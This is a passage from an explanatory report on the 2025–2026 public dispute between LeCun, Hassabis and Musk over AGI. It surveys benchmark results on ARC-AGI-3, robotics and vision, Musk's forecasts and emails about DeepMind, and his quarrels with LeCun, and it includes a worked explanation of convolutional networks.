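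The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, had released a benchmark of this kind two months earlier. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores very low.

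Human testers could solve all the games, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's results page lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 on 2 September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

The highest scores depend on how much information a model can retain. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. An adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The GPT-6 Astra figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

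| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. The standard setup is better for comparing companies on equal terms. But people remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup seems a fair test of whether a system can learn a new game. Even 70.3% is a huge improvement on the March scores.

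Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports LeCun's view that current systems cannot build the world models he argues for. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra built something very similar to a world model when it played games. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and devised its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

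LeCun could answer that a grid of coloured cells is a very simple world. The designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than perception, so nothing moves until the player does. Marcus has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and felt vindicated by Astra, but he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

Practice is another possible explanation for the scores. The foundation believes that leading models had trained, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of tasks resembling its two earlier benchmarks. One of Google's models used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. If companies also trained on large numbers of games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the scores partly reflect that practice. The designers tried to make such training less effective by treating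 two games as too similar if one short program could solve both.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects rather than tasks invented for a test, and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. About a year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

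These results are better evidence of breadth than any single proof. The systems are still far from meeting Hassabis's definition of AGI, though, since the best one fell short of the professional on nearly three in five projects.

### What the models fail to see

LeCun's predictions are more accurate for tasks that people can do without thinking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, Hassabis's laboratory.

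The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and checked whether models answered all four correctly on every repeated try. The five averaged 85.8% by that standard. Occasional mistakes would explain some of the drop, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each of four independent questions correctly would get all four right about 89% of the time. But even small error rates matter for a household robot, which makes thousands of such judgements a day.

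Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The scores probably understate how well the models see in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

Other tests support the same conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks of intuitive visual reasoning. It attributed 53% of them to visual perception, 41% to inferring things that the image does not show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which suggests a weakness in the common approach rather than in one company's product. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

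The same kind of system can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and miscount coffee mugs, as LeCun would expect from Moravec's paradox. That doesn't show the weakness is permanent, and a model that answers 97% of deliberately awkward questions correctly clearly has quite good vision.

### Language models and robots

At Davos, LeCun said that AI systems could pass the bar exam and write code but "don't really deal with the real world", and that this was why nobody had domestic robots. By the autumn, general-purpose models were controlling robots.

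Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 attempts. The test comes close to measuring what LeCun and his co-authors wanted to measure, because it gives a system little time to learn and then changes the conditions. But the robot was simulated, and one that failed this often would not be much help at home.

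Robots also allow a comparison between general models and specialists, which is relevant to the line about proteins and laundry in LeCun's 2026 paper. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems across many robot benchmarks and puts LLMs first and second, ahead of every architecture designed for controlling robots. On five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system now succeeds in at least four attempts out of five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Playground also says robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

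*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compares three ways of controlling the same two-armed robot. In the harder of two object-selection tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it controlled the arms directly from visual input, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. Each attempt with direct control cost about $5. These results are limited because conventional software is a weak baseline, and the study did not test a modern AI model trained specifically for robots.

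Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports a comparison between GPT-6 Astra and specialist robot models. Astra succeeded 66.3% of the time when it controlled robots directly, a higher rate than the specialist models achieved, and 74.8% of the time with the help of OpenAI's coding tool. Astra was still slow and expensive, and had trouble with precise work and coordinating two arms. Most people at IROS, a large robotics conference, expected general and specialist models to divide the work between them. Researchers have begun to try this. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) describes a combination of Astra and the specialist model π0.5 that succeeded at 48% of a set of gripping tasks.

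Specialists did better at puzzles, where a team working on only one task can still compete with the largest laboratories. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a public contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly less in the standard setup, although the contest was a separate evaluation.

The comparisons so far only partly support LeCun and his co-authors. They expected competition to favour specialised systems, but in robotics the most successful systems are general. Specialised systems may still be used where speed and cost matter most.

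### "The G in AGI is nonsense"

In July 2026, before most of these robot results, Andrew Gordon Wilson said that AI had already passed a common-sense notion of AGI. LeCun replied, "The G in AGI is nonsense", and argued that machines still could not drive as people do, do the housework, or understand the physical world as well as a cat does.

LeCun's reply combines his two claims, which don't fit together well. If the "G" is meaningless, no fact about robots can show whether AGI has arrived. His examples make sense only as evidence that machines are not yet at human level. That is a good answer to Wilson if "common-sense AGI" includes physical skills. It is a weaker answer if Wilson meant the ability to discuss, write and reason about nearly anything, since a person who cannot drive or do housework can still do all of that.

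The examples are also becoming less persuasive at different rates. Language models made rapid progress with robots in the four months after the exchange. But to match a cat, a system would have to move quickly through cluttered places it has never seen, and neither a turn-based game nor a slow robot arm tests that.

### How near Hassabis thought AGI was

Hassabis was not defending current LLMs against LeCun. In January he said that AI was "nowhere near" AGI, which he put five to ten years away. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models exactly like today's. Kahn reports that he thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be needed. He wanted systems that could learn from a few examples, learn continuously, remember for longer, and reason and plan better.

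In May Hassabis said at Google's annual conference that AGI was possible within five years and that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of an enormous change driven by AI. His tone was very different, but his forecast had hardly moved, because five years was already the short end of his range. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

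Some of the gaps on Hassabis's list narrowed later in the year. ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to learn from little experience and to plan, and the best models now do both very well in its small worlds. Memory still looks like a weakness, because scores fall far when a model keeps only its notes. Continuous learning is harder to judge. A model that practises with a robot and saves notes has learned something, but the model itself is unchanged and would have to start again without the notes.

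Hassabis also set a standard for creativity that the Riemann proof does not meet. He said AGI would have to produce its own breakthrough conjectures, which he considered "much harder" than tackling existing ones. But Claude helped to prove an existing one, which a person had made in 1859.

### What would count against each man

LeCun's prediction about LLMs would be wrong if a successor to GPT or Claude could control a robot in an unfamiliar house as reliably as a person, after a few practice runs and without a separate world model of the kind his company is building. He might object that such a system was no longer really an LLM. That would be reasonable if the model had learned mainly from video, since he said at Davos that "training on text only" would never be enough. It would be much less reasonable if the gains came from synthetic data, human correction and reinforcement learning, because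 he said in December that those would not work.

No result could refute Hassabis's claim that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, because he could always blame a failure on too little time, memory or data. The more modest claim, that a realistic amount of experience is enough for foundation models to learn most things worth learning, is easier to test. It would be strong evidence against this claim if models kept failing at each new kind of task until companies had trained them on thousands of similar tasks.

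The best time to test AI systems is when a new benchmark appears, using models that companies finished before it was public. In March 2026, models tested this way scored under 1% on games that people could solve. The next such test should come in early 2027, when the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will require players to invent new ideas as well as apply known ones.

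## Why might Musk have sided with Hassabis?

Musk gave no reason for writing "Demis is right", so any explanation is an inference from what he said and did at other times. The best-supported explanation is that he had believed for about a decade that AGI was possible and dangerous, and LeCun had just said the concept made no sense. Musk also had a commercial interest in LeCun being wrong about LLMs. Loyalty to Hassabis is a less likely motive, because Musk had helped found OpenAI largely to stop Hassabis's laboratory from reaching AGI first.

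### What agreement would commit Musk to

Musk may have been agreeing with Hassabis that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He seems not to have discussed that distinction elsewhere, and his usual definition of AGI does not depend on it. He defines AGI by a level that a machine must reach, whereas the distinction concerns the range of problems a machine can learn or solve.

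He may instead have meant that human brains are extremely general. Musk mostly measures machines against people and says little about what kind of intelligence people have. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he compared the possible gap between AI and people to the gap between people and chimpanzees, according to *Elon Musk on AI*, a forum user's summary (SmokingJoe, 2026). The comparison puts all three on a single scale, which is closer to Hassabis's view than to LeCun's, since LeCun thinks that different minds are good at different things. But people could rank above chimpanzees on such a scale and still be unable to learn most of what is computable.

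There is more evidence of Musk's views on Hassabis's third claim, that foundation models are general in the same way as brains. In a February 2016 email published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk told colleagues that linking a large number of deep neural networks "sounds like the right approach or at least a key part". He was surprised that researchers were taking so long to get machines to form concepts, which didn't sound "super hard" to him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems, along with learning without labelled examples, carrying knowledge from one task to another and learning throughout a machine's lifetime.

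Musk wrote this years before LLMs became the industry's main product, and he imagined many linked networks rather than one general model. His companies have since pursued general models. Fortune (2025) reported that he called Grok 4, xAI's chatbot, the smartest AI in the world. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Macrohard, another xAI project, as an attempt to build an agent that could do anything a white-collar worker can. Musk therefore had reason to agree that foundation models can become very broad, whatever he thought of the argument about Turing machines.

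### Musk's forecasts

In the 2016 email, Musk also wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. DeepMind did not build such a mind in that time, but this hardly makes his estimate a mistake, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

His best-known forecast dates from the end of May 2022, when he told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. In Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, the two men set out five tests, which Marcus had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these things:

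- watch a film and explain who the characters are and what they want;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts raised the total to $500,000, but Musk had not responded when the article appeared.

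The 2029 forecast has three years left. AI has made great progress with code and proofs since 2022, as the Riemann proof shows. Cooking looks much harder, because language models still often fail at household tasks, even with a simulated robot. Musk's side could win the bet without a robot cook, because passing three of the five tests is enough. LeCun would not call the winning system human-level if it still could not do housework.

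Musk made a bolder forecast in April 2024. He told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two years. It did not arrive in that time. In March 2026, a month before the two years were up, the best models still failed almost completely at the ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Date of forecast | What Musk expected | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
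|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025, or April 2026 at the latest | Wrong |
| March 2026 | AI overtakes human intelligence | About March 2029 | Open |
| July 2026 | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 | Open |

The forecasts are hard to compare because Musk kept changing what he was predicting. A machine could be smarter than any one person long before it was smarter than everyone combined, and "human intelligence" in the March forecast could mean one person's intelligence or everyone's. None of the dates he gave depends on whether humans are specialists.

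LeCun's scorn on the podcast for people who expected AGI in a year or two was a more direct challenge to Musk. Musk was one of those people, although LeCun did not name him there, because in December 2025 his forecast to Tangen still had about four months left. He may have welcomed a rebuttal from a Nobel laureate for that reason, but this is a guess. Hassabis had not defended short forecasts, and his own was much more cautious than Musk's, so "Demis is right" is very unlikely to have been about dates.

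Hassabis's forecast has since moved closer to Musk's. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, reports that Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. That would be late 2028 or 2029, close to Musk's original date. The two men would still judge AGI by different standards. Hassabis has proposed giving an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and seeing whether it can produce Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity. The test measures original thought, and a machine could outscore the smartest person on most examinations and still fail it.

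### What each man stood to gain

LeCun argues that LLMs are a dead end, and xAI's Grok is an LLM. If investors and customers agreed with him, xAI would find it harder to raise money and attract users. Hassabis's post helps xAI because his claim that foundation models are approximate Turing machines applies to Grok as much as to Google's Gemini. Musk and Hassabis compete for the same customers and researchers, but they both benefit if people believe that this kind of model can become general.

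LeCun had the opposite incentive. He was raising money for AMI Labs, and investors had more reason to fund world models if they thought LLMs would fall short.

Commercial interest may explain why each man wanted to speak publicly, but it doesn't explain their opinions very well, because all three opinions are older than the businesses in question. LeCun objected to the term AGI in 2019, when he worked for a company that later built LLMs. According to 程, Hassabis has planned since founding DeepMind to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else. Musk praised deep neural networks seven years before he started xAI.

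Wadhwa and Marcus suspected a different commercial motive in 2022. They suggested that talk of imminent AGI might help Tesla by drawing attention away from the faults in its self-driving software. But Musk was already optimistic about AI in private emails in 2016, so his optimism may be sincere even if it also helps his businesses.

xAI's later troubles cannot explain a post from December 2025, but Musk's response to them says something about his view of LLMs. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) dates his announcement to 12 March, when he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around". Nine of his 11 co-founders had left since 2024, and Macrohard was reportedly on hold after its leader's departure. LeCun would have expected a company built on LLMs to run into difficulty. Musk blamed the way the company had been put together, and he began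 hiring people from Cursor, which makes coding tools based on such models.

When Musk endorsed him, Hassabis was still running Google DeepMind, a direct competitor to xAI. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, during a restructuring that followed delays to models and several prominent departures, according to Nolan (2026) in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He became the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* reported.

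### Musk's fear of DeepMind

Musk was one of DeepMind's early investors. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in AI companies to "keep an eye on" the technology, not to make a return. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise enough money to stop Google from buying DeepMind. Musk told Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

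OpenAI began partly as a response to Google and DeepMind. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of documents from Musk's lawsuit against the company, opens with a May 2015 email to Musk from Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. The Decoder concluded from the emails that fear of Google and DeepMind had driven Musk from the start.

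The fear was partly about Hassabis himself. In February 2016 Musk told Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a later message in which Brockman and Sutskever reminded Musk that he was worried Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

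PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* draws on court documents to describe Musk's worries about Hassabis. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk's who advised OpenAI, told him that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and urged him to try. Musk suggested talking by phone and doubted that he could slow Hassabis "in a meaningful way". That December he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of staying relevant beside DeepMind unless it changed dramatically, and added, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis."

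Some of this was probably exaggeration. Musk wrote in 2016 that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and he repeated the advice in 2018. A frightening picture of DeepMind also strengthened his demands on OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, he said in January 2018 that the company would certainly fail unless it merged with Tesla, and that December that it had to raise billions of dollars a year or give up. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

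The dispute was still fresh in December 2025. Three months earlier Musk had testified that Page, Hassabis and Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, "did everything they could" to stop Sutskever from leaving Google for OpenAI. He said that Page had not spoken to him since Sutskever left.

Even allowing for exaggeration, the emails are the best evidence of why Musk might have agreed with Hassabis. Musk's worry about an AGI dictatorship implies that he thought AGI was possible. LeCun had dismissed the whole concept, while Musk had spent ten years and a good deal of money on the assumption that someone would build it. The emails also show that Musk thought highly of Hassabis's ability, even if he distrusted him. And even if Musk disliked Hassabis, he could have enjoyed seeing him contradict LeCun, with whom Musk had already quarrelled in public.

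### Musk's endorsements in 2026

Musk endorsed Hassabis again in July 2026, this time on policy. Hassabis had proposed an American-led body to test the most capable AI models before release, with the power to slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The tests would cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deceptive behaviour by the models.

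Musk's response, quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*, was longer and more guarded than his December post. He called the proposal "a thoughtful framework overall" and "a good starting point for discussions". In the *Economist* interview, published later that month, he described his own scheme, in which competing laboratories would examine one another's new models for a week or two before release. Their findings would show when the government needed to step in. According to SmokingJoe, he reasoned that competitors would have every incentive to keep each other honest. Both men wanted models checked before release, but Hassabis wanted a permanent body to do it rather than rival companies.

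On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety research could catch up. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, having companies in democratic countries coordinate, and eventually reaching a global agreement that included China. Musk replied, "Dario is right."

Bates (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, reported this as support for a slowdown, which is a fair reading. Gulf News went further in its summary of *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, reporting that Musk, Altman and Amodei all called for a slowdown, stronger safeguards and government-backed oversight. LeCun and his co-authors made the same kind of mistake in February, when they credited Musk with Hassabis's whole argument.

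Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, thought that Musk had given up nothing by posting. Altman had at least promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, but Musk promised nothing in his three-word post. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within two days, and Grech noted on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had defended it since. He also pointed out that Musk had signed a letter in 2023 calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The letter appeared that March, the same month Musk started xAI, according to OpenAI.

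A few weeks before he endorsed Amodei, Musk had told employees of Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible for people to control. He concluded that SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026) objected in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that being first would be pointless if nobody could control the result. Musk's position makes more sense if he would prefer everyone to slow down together but wants to be ahead if they don't. That would fit both his remark to Cursor's staff and his support for Amodei, who was calling for a coordinated slowdown. But Musk has not explained it that way, and the post on its own could equally have come from someone with no intention of slowing down.

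Musk's July and September endorsements concerned things companies could do, so people can compare them with SpaceX's behavior. His December 2025 post concerned the nature of human intelligence and called for no action, so nothing he has done since can show how much of Hassabis's argument he accepted. The July endorsement is the closest comparison because Musk explained himself more fully then. He agreed with Hassabis's general aim and had his own ideas about the details, and the same may well have been true in December.

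## What else have Musk and LeCun disputed in public?

Musk and LeCun have argued in public since at least March 2024, mostly about how soon AI will surpass people and how Musk runs xAI. LeCun has twice answered Musk's claims about AI by pointing out that machines still can't learn to drive the way a teenager does. LeCun has been right about Musk's short deadlines, but the longer ones have not yet passed. None of these disputes was about whether human intelligence is general, which is what LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about in December 2025.

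### Learning to drive in 20 hours

In March 2024 Musk predicted on X that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that if so, AI systems could already teach themselves to drive in 20 hours, "like any 17-year-old". VCPost's *Elon Musk Says AI Will 'Probably' be Smarter Than 'All Humans Combined'* (2024) took the reply as a criticism of Tesla's self-driving project. LeCun's wording, which Business Today (2024) also quotes, supports that reading. He wrote that "we (you)" still had no reliable self-driving cars despite having millions of hours of labelled training data.

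Even one million hours is 50,000 times the teenager's 20. LeCun was therefore complaining about how slowly machines learn, and his complaint would still have applied to a car that drove perfectly after millions of hours of training. Two years later, he and his co-authors made speed of learning the measure of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

The comparison makes the teenager seem to learn faster than they do, because the 20 hours leave out 17 years of watching things move and learning what happens when they collide. Driving lessons only add the pedals, the steering wheel and the rules of the road. LeCun would probably agree, because he thinks machines lack this background knowledge and that world models should supply it.

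His reply also could not refute a forecast about 2029. No machine could quickly learn to drive in 2024, which suggested that researchers had a long way to go, but didn't show how fast they would get there.

LeCun added that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason "much better than the biggest LLMs". His claim about the physical world is still defensible, but his claim about reasoning no longer is, at least for abstract problems, because an LLM has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

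Musk also predicted that superhuman AI could arrive as early as the next year. The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’* reports that LeCun rejected the date but had no doubt that AI would eventually overtake people. He thought this would take a completely different kind of technology from the LLMs then in use.

### The xAI job advertisement

Their longest quarrel began on 27 May 2024, when Musk encouraged people on X to apply for jobs at xAI. He wanted applicants who would pursue the truth "without regard to popularity or political correctness". The company had just raised $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Elon Musk is recruiting xAI staffers*.

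LeCun answered with a mock advertisement of his own, which Xataka On's *Elon Musk and Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Are Openly at War* reproduces. He advised people to join xAI if they could stand a boss who claimed that their work would be finished next year "(no pressure)" and that it would kill everyone. LeCun also contrasted Musk's claim to be devoted to truth with the "crazy-ass conspiracy theories" Musk posted on X.

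The first two complaints describe what LeCun thought it would be like to work for Musk. They don't show that Musk was inconsistent, since a technology can be both close and dangerous. In the third, LeCun does accuse Musk of inconsistency, by contrasting his behaviour on X with the standard in his own advertisement.

Musk responded by attacking LeCun's work. When LeCun described himself as a scientist rather than a business or product person, Musk wrote that he was "just following orders", apparently meaning Meta's. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that LeCun told Musk he didn't seem to understand how research works, and Musk asked what research LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun said he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, and Musk replied, "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!"

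LeCun's 80 papers in 29 months, nearly three a month, show that he was still active in research. The count is little evidence of how important the papers were, and Musk didn't ask about their importance. SiliconANGLE wrote that the conversation was becoming "a little bit puerile for two gifted men".

Part of the dispute was a serious disagreement about whether publishing research matters. LeCun wrote that technological marvels "don't just pop out of the vacuum", according to VentureBeat. He argued that they depend on years or decades of research shared through technical papers, and that progress would slow to a crawl if scientists stopped sharing it. VentureBeat reports that Musk dismissed the importance of publishing.

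xAI was not completely secretive. Shibu, a reporter for *Entrepreneur*, notes that the company had made the model behind its chatbot Grok publicly available that March. Outsiders can run and modify a model released in this way. But they can't tell from the model alone how its makers trained it or what they tried that failed, which is the kind of information LeCun wanted companies to share.

LeCun cited the convolutional neural network, or ConvNet, which he had helped invent, as an example of research that industry relies on. Musk replied that Tesla no longer used ConvNets much. LeCun said he was "curious to know" how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software could possibly understand camera images in real time without them.

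### What a convolutional network does with an image

A computer stores a black and white photograph as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A convolutional network slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the photograph. At each position, it multiplies every number in the filter by the pixel underneath and adds up the results. The total is high where the image resembles the pattern in the filter.

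Take a filter three pixels wide and three high, with −1 in every cell of its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. It subtracts the brightness on its left from the brightness on its right, so it detects places where an image changes from dark to light. Suppose the image is five pixels wide, and in every row the first three pixels are black (0) and the last two are white (1). The filter fits in three positions across the image:

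| Image columns under the filter | Total for the left column | Total for the right column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The results form a new grid, with high values near the edge between black and white and zeros elsewhere. A layer of the network applies many filters and produces a grid for each. The next layer slides its own filters over those grids, so it can detect combinations of edges, such as corners. It also covers a larger area of the original image, because a three-by-three filter applied to the output of another three-by-three filter depends on a five-by-five patch of pixels. After enough layers, the network can detect a wheel or a pedestrian.

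Engineers don't choose the numbers in the filters. The network starts with random ones and learns better ones from example images.

The method greatly reduces calculation. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a three-by-three filter uses the same nine numbers everywhere and needs about 9 million multiplications. If each result depended on every pixel instead, a grid of the same size would need about a trillion multiplications, and the network would have to learn a trillion separate numbers. Reusing the filter also lets a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner of the image detect it anywhere.

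The saving is possible because neighbouring pixels are usually related, a fact LeCun also relied on in his argument about the scrambled optic nerve.

### Why LeCun's part in the invention mattered

LeCun is best known for developing convolutional networks, according to Fortune (2025). The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had described a network with this kind of structure in 1980, but in 1989 LeCun demonstrated a system that learned to recognise handwritten digits. According to Columbia Engineering, a dean introducing him at a talk there said it had "stunned the world". In 2013 convolutional networks became the standard way to recognise images, and companies put them into products within months.

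Musk was therefore questioning the research record of someone whose ideas had helped computers interpret camera images, which Tesla's cars have to do. ConvNets illustrated LeCun's general point well, because the research was public decades before carmakers needed it. But they didn't answer Musk's question about the past five years, which LeCun had answered with the number of his papers.

The two men's statements about Tesla are compatible, because Musk said only that the company didn't use ConvNets "much", while LeCun doubted that it could do without them entirely. By 2024 engineers could instead use a transformer, the design behind most LLMs, which can process an image by cutting it into patches and comparing every patch with every other. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains 2,500 patches of 20 by 20, so it requires 6.25 million comparisons. Doubling the image's width and height multiplies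 the comparisons by 16, but a convolutional filter's computation by only about four. LeCun's question about real-time video was sensible, because a car has to process detailed images from several cameras many times a second.

Transformers also came from a published paper, by Google researchers in 2017, so Musk's reply would not have shown that published research is unimportant even if Tesla had switched to them completely.

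### Musk's politics and his products

LeCun also objected to Musk's conduct outside AI. During the quarrel in May, he wrote that he very much disliked Musk's "vengeful politics, his conspiracy theories, and his hype".

On Sunday 2 June, LeCun set out his view of Musk at greater length. He liked Musk's cars, rockets, solar energy systems and satellites, and owned two Teslas, a 2015 Model S and a 2023 one. But he disagreed with Musk on several issues. Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over ‘blatantly false’ predictions* (2024) lists these as Musk's treatment of scientists and news organisations, his predictions and his spreading of conspiracy theories. Musk did not answer directly, but posted a meme the same day mocking LeCun's posts, Shibu reports.

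Two years later, LeCun still distinguished between Musk and his companies' products. In June 2026 he told CNBC that he admired SpaceX's achievements, drove a Tesla and found the satellite internet service Starlink useful, according to Spider's Web's *Elon Musk miał zdominować AI. Pionier branży* (2026). So his scorn for Musk's AI forecasts was not simply a dislike of everything Musk does. But neither Musk's record in cars and rockets nor LeCun's opinion of his politics is a good guide to whether Musk is right about AI.

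### "Kind of a failure"

In the same interview, LeCun called xAI "kind of a failure, frankly", because its founding team had left. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* quotes him as saying that Musk would now find it very difficult to hire top AI researchers, since he had "not behaved in sort of very good ways" towards the previous team.

The facts about the team were correct. The two co-founders who remained in March had also left since. According to Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a ‘Failure’*, Musk reportedly forced out the last of them, Ross Nordeen, who abruptly lost access to xAI's systems and the company's group chat. Gizmodo thought it was hard to deny that LeCun's 2024 warning about Musk as a boss had been right. The departures are consistent with that warning, but Gizmodo also notes that the founders said little about why they left. LeCun's original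 complaints were about Musk's forecasts, his talk of catastrophe and his conspiracy theories, and he had not yet accused Musk of treating employees badly.

LeCun's second argument was that xAI rented its "huge infrastructure" to other companies because Musk had no other way to recover the cost. Google and Anthropic have both used it. TechSpot reports that the part of SpaceX that includes xAI made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

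LeCun doubted that xAI could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. Renting out computers is an odd business for a company that set out to build the best AI, because it supplies rivals with one of the things they need most, though the business is legitimate and demand was high.

He didn't think those companies were safe either. He said that all the AI laboratories were losing money and that investors were paying for most people's use of their products. He expected "a big bubble explosion" unless OpenAI and Anthropic raised their prices and cut their costs.

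LeCun's criticisms of how Musk ran xAI don't support his technical case against LLMs. He thought xAI was behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which also build LLMs, so LLMs can't be what set xAI back.

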